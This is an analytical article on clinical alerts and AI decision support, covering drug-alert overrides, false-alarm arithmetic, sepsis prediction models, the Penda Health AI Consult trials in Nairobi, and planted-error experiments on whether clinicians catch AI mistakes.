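Inappropriate overrides seem to harm patients. In cases where the patient received the drug, the Boston researchers found 16.5 injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The people who judged the injuries did not know how their colleagues had rated the overrides, which strengthens the finding. However, 52 of the 56 injuries might have had another cause, and many consisted of an abnormal heart-rhythm measurement called a prolonged QTc. The patient's QTc before treatment was also among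 the criteria for judging an override, so a case in which the patient started with a high value was more likely to count as both an inappropriate override and an injury. The sixfold difference may therefore overstate the effect of the override itself. O'Sullivan's team found that only five of 44 studies assessed clinical outcomes.

Chart reviewers cannot tell whether the doctor read the alert before dismissing it. These studies therefore show that prescribing is often sound even when the override rate is high, but they do not show whether the prescribers paid attention to the alerts.

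### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a fairly accurate alert for a rare condition is usually wrong when it goes off. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have a condition, and that an alert has a sensitivity of 80% (it goes off for 80% of patients with the condition) and a specificity of 90% (it does not go off for 90% of patients without it). The alert would go off correctly for 16 patients and falsely for 98, so about 86% of the alerts would be false.

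| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Does not have it | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

The share of alerts that are right, called the positive predictive value, is 16 / 114, or about 14%. In general, with prevalence p (the share of patients who have the condition),

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

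The healthy group is so large that even a small error rate within it produces far more false alerts than true ones. Making the alert perfectly sensitive would help little, since only 20 of 118 alerts, or 17%, would be true. Halving the false alarms, with a specificity of 95%, would raise the share of true alerts to 25%. Using the original software on a ward where 200 in 1,000 patients have the condition would raise it to 67%, with 160 true alerts and 80 false ones. The designers might reasonably call the alert accurate on both wards, but staff on the first would see mostly false alerts and staff on the second mostly true ones.

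An alert that is right 14% of the time is still informative, because it raises the chance that a patient has the condition from 2% to 14%, while the absence of an alert lowers it to under half a percent. Whether staff should act on it depends on how long checking takes and how much it helps patients. If each check takes five minutes, the 114 alerts take nine and a half hours, or about 36 minutes for each true case. That is worthwhile for a fatal condition. But if staff had already spotted 12 of the 16 patients with the condition, the alerts would add only four, at nearly two and a half hours each, and that time would be taken from other patients. If the alert concerns a harmless duplicate prescription, even a one-minute check may not be worthwhile. Pharmaceutical Press, in an article for health professionals, accepts that staff can justifiably ignore low-value or false alerts.

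In some places the alerts are worse than in this example. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* describes an emergency department where reviewers found only 28 of 382 alerts, or 7.3%, clinically relevant. The department generated 39,286 alerts over ten months, not 382 as Pharmaceutical Press reports. The researchers took the 382 from the 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, expecting these to be the less relevant ones, so the 7.3% probably understates the value of the department's other alerts.

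A policy of ignoring such alerts is a problem because the 16 true ones look like the 98 false ones. In the worked example, if alerts arrive in random order, a doctor has about a 22% chance of seeing at least ten false alerts before her first true one. By then she may be closing each alert before she has read it. If she reads one alert in five carefully, whatever its content, she will catch about three of the 16 patients.

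*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (January 2026) describes this as a form of automatism, in which clinicians override alerts out of habit and overlook the true ones. The mechanism is plausible, and many who write about alerts assume it, but it is hard to demonstrate. Ray and colleagues point out that if fatigue were the main cause, override rates should be similar for every type of alert. In the outpatient clinics, the rates ranged from under 30% for duplicate drugs to 85% for suggestions to switch to a drug on the approved list, so doctors were evidently distinguishing between types. They may have misjudged how serious the interaction warnings were, in which case clearer warnings would help more than fewer warnings.

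Ray's team proposes measuring alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. This would at least distinguish a doctor who has stopped paying attention from one who never agreed with the alert. The measure has not yet been validated, and few hospitals could calculate it today because someone would have to keep reviewing charts. Only three of the 22 reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate.

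Removing the worst alerts has so far done little to bring prescribers' attention back, although it should eventually do so if habit alone explains why they ignore alerts. After one provider switched off its interaction alerts of intermediate severity, prescribers accepted the warning in 7.4% of orders that triggered one, an increase of only 2.1 percentage points. The 2024 review of interaction alerts also found high override rates, even after adjustments had significantly cut the number of alerts. The habit may outlast its cause, or the remaining alerts may still have been mostly wrong, and the logs are consistent with both explanations.

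### Sepsis prediction

The drug alerts above mostly apply fixed rules that a pharmacist could look up. The same problem occurs with sepsis prediction software that learns from data on past patients. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, from April 2026, cites research that associates each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. A clinician can check a drug-interaction warning by looking up the two drugs it names, but to check a high sepsis score she has to examine the patient and decide whether the score reflects something she has missed.

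Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. A 2021 study by outside researchers and several later ones found that it separated septic patients from others poorly. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than one without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs of 0.47 to 0.83 from the external tests. One fault was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, even though a doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually suspects an infection already.

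Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, all of which had tuned it. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the first version on every measure at every site. It generally scored lower than the published results for some rival systems, including the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Henry and colleagues had studied the adoption of TREWS and its effect on treatment times in 2022.

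The better model still produces mostly false alerts. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model would flag 60% of the septic patients. At that threshold, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. Staff would have to see three to seven patients without sepsis for each one with it, compared with six to thirteen for the old version. A good AUC does not prevent this, as the formula above shows. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of the encounters in the analysis involved sepsis. With 60% sensitivity and 83% specificity, only 13% of alerts there would be correct.

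Those figures count each hospital stay once. But the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and a nurse who sees a high score wants to know what is likely to happen on her shift. The researchers found that sepsis followed within four hours of a high score only 2% to 4% of the time. With a 12-hour window, a hospital would have to deal with 21 to 35 high scores for each case of sepsis. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours considerably reduces the number of alerts, but those that remain are no more likely to be right.

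Many septic patients get no warning. The threshold leaves out 40% of them by design. Epic also advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and at Michigan 30% of septic patients met the criteria for sepsis before the model could give a usable score. With both limits combined, the alert would reach about 42 of every 100 septic patients there, and staff would have to notice without it that the other 58 were ill.

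When the model correctly flagged a patient, its alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site, before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. This lead time is the best argument for tolerating the false alarms, but it is weakened because the researchers identified sepsis partly from those same orders. The cases therefore exclude patients whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated, and a live alert may itself have prompted some of the orders. The study did not measure whether the alerts reduced deaths, or how many alerts staff read, checked or dismissed.

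Hospitals have been slow to act on the findings about the first version. According to Epic figures quoted by Wong's team, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. Staff who ignore most of the old model's sepsis alerts may be judging it better than the managers who left it running.

### An alert that was almost impossible to override

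A hospital could make important alerts harder to ignore. Brian Strom and colleagues tested this in Philadelphia, in a randomised trial published in 2010. The alerts concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. According to Penn Medicine, the university health system where Strom worked, he considered this one of the very few drug interactions that research had shown to matter, so false alarms should have been less of a problem than usual.

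The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. The control group kept the existing procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened after a clinician ordered both drugs. In the other group, the computer blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers called this a nearly hard stop.

Clinicians who met the block gave up the order in 111 of 194 cases (57.2%), against 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. "Gave up" means not reordering the drug within ten minutes, so a doctor who reordered it after 15 minutes would still count as a success for the block. Even so, an effect this large is hard to dismiss. In the other 43% of cases, clinicians went through the inconvenient procedure and ordered the drug anyway.

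The university's review board stopped the trial after six months. Four patients in the nearly-hard-stop group had received urgently needed treatment late, two of them warfarin and two the antibiotic. According to Penn Medicine, none were harmed. The board had at first refused to approve the trial because it thought the block was so obviously effective that withholding it from the control patients would be unethical.

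The trial's early end does not settle whether the block did more harm than good. If clinicians had given up orders at the control group's rate, they would have dropped about 26 of the 194 instead of 111. The block therefore prevented about 85 extra orders, or roughly 21 for each of the four known delays. Some of those 85 patients might otherwise have bled, and a serious bleed is worse than a late dose that does no damage. Nobody had measured this benefit when the board weighed it against the delays, and the published results give no count of bleeds avoided.

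Forcing clinicians to respond also changes the purpose of their review. An ordinary alert leaves the final decision with the doctor, who may have information the software lacks. About 300 patients a year at the Philadelphia hospitals still receive both drugs, and for some of them, such as certain patients with HIV, this is the right treatment. A block protects patients from inattentive doctors but makes it harder for attentive ones to overrule the computer, so it is justified only if the computer is nearly always right. Sepsis alerts are much less accurate than that. If a rule made staff start treatment whenever the new Epic model raised an alert, most of the patients treated under it would not have sepsis.

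## Trials of language-model advice in working clinics

AI Consult is a tool used at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. It comments on the whole consultation, from the history and tests to the diagnosis and treatment, whereas a drug alert or sepsis score covers only one kind of danger. Three studies have examined AI Consult since 2024. In two of them, doctors read both the AI's advice and the clinician's notes, so they could judge whether the advice was right before asking whether the clinician had followed it.

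Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who can diagnose and prescribe independently after three years of study and a year of supervised practice. The advice came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that newer models have since surpassed. The clinician writes her own notes and plan, and the model comments on them.

### Advice on request

In the first version of the tool, which Penda introduced in February 2024, clinicians clicked a button during the visit and chose the kind of feedback they wanted. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on its use at 16 clinics from July to September 2024. Clinicians used the tool in 47% of 78,366 consultations. By September the rate was 41% at one clinic and 81% at another.

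Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) gathered the views of 42 Penda staff on this version in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. According to Agweyu and colleagues, clinicians told the team they lost confidence in the tool when its advice did not suit the setting, for example when it suggested a drug the clinic could not supply.

For the safety review, 30 Kenyan doctors examined 1,469 encounters in which a clinician had asked for comprehensive advice. They compared the notes before the advice, the advice and the final notes. They found that 99% of the advice agreed with local guidelines and that 3.4% contained something invented or inaccurate. Some of these errors were easy to spot, as when the model expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", into "female genital circumcision". Others were subtler, such as a warning about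 an oxygen saturation of 95%, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

Clinicians made no change in response to the advice in 917 encounters (62%), a minor change in 358 and a major change in 194. One major change helped a child whose notes mentioned cough and abdominal pain. The model's advice was that the child's chronic soiling might be due to constipation. The clinician then examined the child, added the diagnosis and prescribed laxatives.

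These clinicians had asked for the advice, so the 62% does not measure silent non-use. Many of their notes also needed no correction. But in 362 encounters, the model gave helpful guidance about a risky plan and the clinicians kept the plan. The records do not show whether they read the guidance and disagreed, or glanced at a long answer and moved on.

### How much harmful advice reached the final notes

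The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%). They judged that this advice influenced the final note in 67 of these, with the clinician adopting it fully in 25 and partly in 42. In one case, the clinician followed a recommendation that led to an inappropriate antibiotic prescription. In another, the clinician overrode unsafe advice, made the correct diagnosis and referred the patient.

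The tool also helped remove risks that were already in the clinician's notes, fully in 67 encounters and partly in 51. The paper's abstract describes the risks in all 118 encounters as fully mitigated, but its results do not. The paper also uses several denominators, which produce very different percentages.

| Outcome | Count | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice fully or partly in the final notes | 67 | 115 encounters with harmful advice | 58% |
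| Harmful advice fully or partly in the final notes | 67 | All 1,469 encounters | 4.6% |
| Existing risk fully or partly removed | 118 | All 1,469 encounters | 8.0% |
| Existing risk fully removed | 67 | 552 encounters in which the clinician changed the notes | 12.1% |
| Existing risk fully or partly removed | 118 | 480 encounters with an existing risk and helpful advice | 25% |

The last row combines the 118 successes with the 362 encounters in which clinicians did not follow helpful guidance. The paper gives 22% for the same comparison, apparently because it also counts risky plans for which the model gave no helpful guidance.

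In absolute numbers, the tool removed or reduced more risks than it introduced. But Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice, and they seem to have adopted it more than twice as readily. The difference is probably smaller than it looks. The team audited the 37 most serious cases and found that most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a mistake already in the clinician's notes. If a clinician prescribes the wrong antibiotic and the model approves it, the mistake stays in the final notes and counts as adopted harmful advice, even though she would have made it without the tool. But helpful advice counts as adopted only if she changes something.

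The other 48 harmful recommendations (42%) did not influence the final notes. Clinicians may not have recognised all of these errors, because they left their notes unchanged in most encounters, and someone who ignored all of the model's advice would also have avoided every harmful change. Penda's quality team checked the follow-up records of patients whose clinicians had received harmful advice and found no resulting injuries.

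### A traffic light on every visit

Penda rebuilt the tool so that clinicians no longer had to ask for advice. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe the second version in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to the model, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick and means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell, which she can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can still keep her plan.

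Penda's staff changed many details after watching clinicians use the tool. An early design called the model only when the patient was leaving for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The first display had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could set off another, and the team had to relax its standard for a complete history because it was producing too many red alerts. These changes addressed the alert fatigue seen in older prescribing systems.

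From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode", checking notes and logging the model's responses without showing them to the clinician. Ordinary alert logs cannot show whether a clinician who corrects a prescription after a warning would have corrected it anyway. The shadow group provided this baseline by showing how often clinicians made such corrections without a warning. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, but its tables add up to 39,579 (20,589 with the tool and 18,990 without it).

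Penda's managers most closely tracked the left-in-red rate, the share of visits in which the AI's last response in at least one category was red, its most severe warning. If a clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic, gets a red alert and deletes the prescription, the model checks the notes again and will probably return yellow or green. If she acknowledges the alert but keeps the antibiotic, the visit stays in red. Korom and colleagues point out that a high rate may mean that clinicians did not see the alerts, did not read them or chose not to follow them.

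### Coaching brought the left-in-red rate down

The left-in-red rate began at 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the warnings were leaving almost as many problems uncorrected as those who could not. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good, so it looked into why staff were not acting on them.

Some of the reasons were practical. The responses were slow when many clinicians used the tool at once, and engineers reworked the software until the average wait was under three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had left the room, so the patient might already be collecting the medicine when the warning about it appeared. Penda coached these clinicians to type during the visit and wait for the response before taking the next step.

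It also appointed a respected colleague at each clinic as a "peer champion" to share advice on using the tool. Managers discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved care, and sent each clinician her own left-in-red rate and her decile rank among her colleagues. Many clinicians were surprised by how they compared. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the shadow group.

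Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of their visits in which the first response in any category was red fell from 45% to 35%, with no similar fall in the shadow group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, and it probably was in part. But clinicians may also have learned to write notes that the model was less likely to flag.

Not everyone responded to the coaching. Among the clinicians who acted on the alerts most (the 10th percentile), the left-in-red rate fell from 20% to zero. It rose again towards the end of the study among those who acted on them least (the 90th percentile), and Korom and colleagues suspect these clinicians were generally disengaged. A clinic's average can therefore improve a great deal while the patients of a few clinicians benefit little.

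It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from coaching. The tool had a larger effect in March and April, when the coaching took place, than in February. But by then Penda had also made the software faster and refined its instructions to the model, and the clinicians had been using the tool for a month.

The left-in-red rate measures how often clinicians leave a red warning unresolved, not how well they oversee the model. Independent doctors found a treatment error in 68% of the visits that ended with a red warning about treatment, and a diagnostic error in only 46% of those that ended with one about diagnosis, so many clinicians who did not follow a red alert may have been right. One clinician complained that she got red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting everything. If she gives the injection, which may well be the right decision,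 her left-in-red rate goes up and her manager sees a worse score. A clinician with a rate of zero has either never received a mistaken final warning or has followed one.

The green tick has the opposite problem, since the same doctors found treatment errors in 34% of visits that ended in green for treatment. A clinician who takes the tick to mean the treatment is correct could miss a mistake she would otherwise have noticed, an omission error caused by automation bias.

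### Fewer errors in the notes

To measure the effect on care, 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. In the main period, from March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the history and 10% fewer in choosing tests. In February, before the coaching, they made only 4% fewer treatment errors, and the confidence interval included zero.

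These percentages are relative to a high starting point. By the paper's calculation, the tool prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14, which implies that the share of visits with such an error fell from roughly 57% to 49%. Even with the AI checking every visit, the doctors thought about half had something seriously wrong with the treatment, but they often disagreed about which ones. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was between 0.22 and 0.29.

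The doctors judged the notes without seeing the patients. Since the tool prompts clinicians to document more, some of the improvement may be in the documentation rather than the care. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Better documentation could explain much of the improvement in history-taking, but it less easily explains why there were fewer wrong diagnoses. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

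OpenAI paid for the study, selected the doctors who rated the notes, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Several authors worked for OpenAI and most of the others for Penda, so the companies that made and deployed the tool were also evaluating it. Random allocation and blinded ratings offer some protection against bias in the error rates, but they don't protect the more promotional results, such as the finding that every clinician with the tool who answered a survey said it improved care. Only 36 of the 57 clinicians with the tool answered, and the disengaged ones were probably the least likely to reply.

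Two patients whose cases staff reported as safety incidents died. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The model produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician was in the shadow group and could not see them. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. The model recommended giving oxygen and reassessing the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw this advice, because the case happened early on, when red alerts did not always appear and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them.

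### The randomised trial

The third study, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, mainly tested whether patients benefit. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the second version of the tool. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and analysed the results for 9,347. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) dates the study's publication to 26 June 2026. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the study. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

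The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% refers to the adjusted odds, and the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool.

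The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The trial's result makes a benefit that large unlikely but does not rule out a small one. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

A panel of six Kenyan family doctors rated the notes from 2,000 consultations and preferred those written with the tool. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But the researchers found no improvement in several decisions they checked, such as whether patients with a fever got the right antibiotic treatment. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement in ratings came from better care and how much from better notes.

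Two features of the trial may have reduced the tool's apparent effect. The researchers added no incentives to use it, whereas in the earlier study Penda had needed a campaign to get clinicians to act on the alerts. The trial also started in the same network four days after that study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably already used the tool and may have kept what they learned from it.

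Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, described to NPR a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert from the tool recommended checking his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri said she would have missed it on any other day. She finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time, and the rest less helpful but rarely wrong.

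### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 918 of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified.

The last figure covers every decision, including decisions to follow the advice, so it is not the share of refusals that were wrong. The paper's text gives only the totals, so the following breakdown comes from matching the counts on its flow diagram to those totals.

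| Panel's rating of the alert | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 | 424 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 6 | 14 | 11 | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| **All alerts** | **195** | **573** | **232** | **1,000** |
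| Decisions the panel considered justified | 180 | 86 | 18 | 284 |

In most of the unjustified decisions (487 of 716), clinicians followed only part of the advice. They refused it in another 214 and followed it in full in 15. The panel thought only 18 of the 232 refusals were justified, which gives little support to the idea that clinicians ignore AI because they know better.

The panel's standard was demanding, however. It considered 180 of the decisions to follow an alert fully to be justified, exactly the number of safe alerts that clinicians followed fully. This suggests that the panel mainly judged whether the advice was good, and less whether the clinician had a reason for her decision. If a clinician skipped a recommended test because the patient had already had it elsewhere, but did not write this down, her decision would look unjustified to anyone reading the notes.

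The table also offers a little direct evidence on whether clinicians notice bad advice. The panel rated 42 alerts as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians rejected 17 of these (40%), compared with 206 of the 918 safe ones (22%). If they had rejected alerts without regard to quality, they would have rejected only nine or ten of the 42. They therefore distinguished good advice from bad to some extent, but they at least partly followed the other 25. In some of those cases, they may have used a sound part of the advice and dropped the rest.

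Because there were so few unsafe alerts, the true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 56%. The observed rate of 40% is close to the 42% of harmful recommendations in the 2024 review that did not influence the final notes. This may be a coincidence, because the two studies used different versions of the tool and defined harmful advice differently.

### An emergency department where use fell

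At Penda, the software now checks every visit automatically. Doctors in an emergency department that tested SHAKED, a system built on several language models, had to open the tool themselves. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the study, which appeared in *Nature Medicine*. Over four weeks, researchers followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the system. Experts considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events. But the share of doctors using the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

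The odds that a doctor would open the system also fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). If that decline is steady, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance after four hours and about a 10% chance after eight. Doctors would then get the least help from the system late in their shifts, when they are most tired.

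Yesil attributes the overall decline to fatigue during shifts, but doctors are as tired after eight hours in the first week as in the fourth, so fatigue alone should produce the same pattern every week. Something else must have changed over the month. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have concluded that the system was not worth the extra clicks. Even the hourly decline may partly reflect how busy the department gets later in a shift, or the kind of work that remains by then.

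The odds that doctors would use the system were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they opened it where they expected the most help. Nobody announced a refusal, so the non-use was silent, but some of it may have been a sensible way to spend limited time. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

Hospital managers could easily have heard a more favourable account than the trial's. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) describes what is apparently the same system, called Shaked, at Rambam hospital in Haifa. Its developers said it had cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes. In the trial, according to Yesil, consultations were 9.4 minutes quicker with the system, but the difference was not statistically significant.

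Clinicians do not always stop using language models after trying them. In a one-month hospital pilot described in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, 18 of 28 senior doctors used a model every day and five stopped after trying it. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* found that clinicians reported sustained use over two months, but shifted from using the model for clinical reasoning towards using it for documentation and summaries. In both cases, doctors could use the model for whatever they found helpful. A safety check, however, has to work when doctors do not think they need help, which is when they are least likely to open it.

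### Too few AI errors to study

These studies provide much more evidence about whether clinicians follow good advice than about whether they catch bad advice, mainly because most of the advice was good. A clinician who followed every red alert in the Penda trial would have acted on safe advice about 92% of the time without exercising any oversight, and her patients would probably have done well. She would also have looked like an ideal user by most of the measures in these studies. The few errors she let through would be hard to find without a panel of doctors to read the notes.

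Researchers therefore have to review many real cases to measure how well clinicians catch AI errors. To estimate a catch rate of around 40% to within ten percentage points, they would need about 90 faulty outputs. With 42 faulty alerts in every 1,000, the panel would have had to read more than 2,000 to find that many. At SHAKED's rate of one inappropriate output in 100, it would take about 9,000. The number will rise as models improve, which is one reason researchers plant errors and watch how clinicians respond.

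## Experiments on whether clinicians catch AI errors

In a planted-error experiment, researchers put mistakes into some of an AI system's outputs, ask clinicians to work through the whole set, and count how many mistakes go uncorrected. The share that clinicians correct estimates how often the last three links in the chain from output to correction all hold. Most of these experiments don't test the first link, because they put the output in front of the participants. If the researchers also randomly give some clinicians a version without the mistakes, they can measure how much the wrong advice changed clinicians' decisions.

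### Four faulty drafts

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues directly tested whether physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patient portal messages, which patients send to their doctors through a secure online account. According to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area each went through 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit a draft before "sending" it.

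Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft had a typo in the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Only five of the 20 physicians caught that error.

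At least 13 physicians missed each error, and on average they missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. One physician corrected all four. In the survey afterwards, 75% agreed that the drafts were safe to use and 90% that they were trustworthy.

Some physicians must also have edited a faulty draft without correcting the error. For each error, at least 13 physicians missed it and at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four changed something else. A hospital that used edits as evidence of review would have concluded that these physicians had read the draft carefully.

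Every physician in the study worked from drafts, so nobody knows how many would have made the same mistakes unaided. A doctor unaware of the new vaccination guidance could have read the draft carefully and still missed the error. The two-thirds figure therefore reflects both over-reliance on the AI and ordinary gaps in knowledge and attention. Biro's team suggested that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant, which is plausible, but they didn't vary the number of errors to test it.

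### Randomised trials of wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with a comparison group, conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. Half the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

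Graders scored each physician's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. The average was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the partly faulty advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The share of cases in which the physician's first-choice diagnosis was right was 18.3 points lower with the faulty advice. That advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so the drop on those three was presumably about twice as large, unless the errors also worsened physicians' performance on the other three. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

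All 44 physicians had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether training helped, and untrained physicians might have done worse. The trial also had no group without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice but not how wrong advice compares with none.

Explanations may not help clinicians catch AI errors, even though they give clinicians something to check. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained significant errors.

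Clinicians can also classify an image correctly and still act on the AI's mistake. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation from October 2026, asked trainee doctors to assign breast images to a standard risk category and then choose the patient's management. When the AI's estimate was wrong but the trainee had chosen the right category, 19.4% still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. The reverse, a wrong category with the right management, occurred in 4.3% of evaluations. Measuring only whether trainees chose the right category would have missed the first kind of error.

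### Earlier experiments with scans and heart tracings

Clinicians followed wrong machine readings long before language models. *Black Box Warning* mentions a study of automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and one in ten cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. The paper also cites an experiment in which radiologists misclassified mammograms after receiving suggestions they believed came from an AI program.

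Experience seems to help clinicians catch AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. When the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The drop clearly shrank with experience, but with so few readers, one expert who was unusually unwilling to defer to the AI could have produced much of this pattern.

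Researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. Doctors who edit AI-drafted letters always see the AI's suggestion first.

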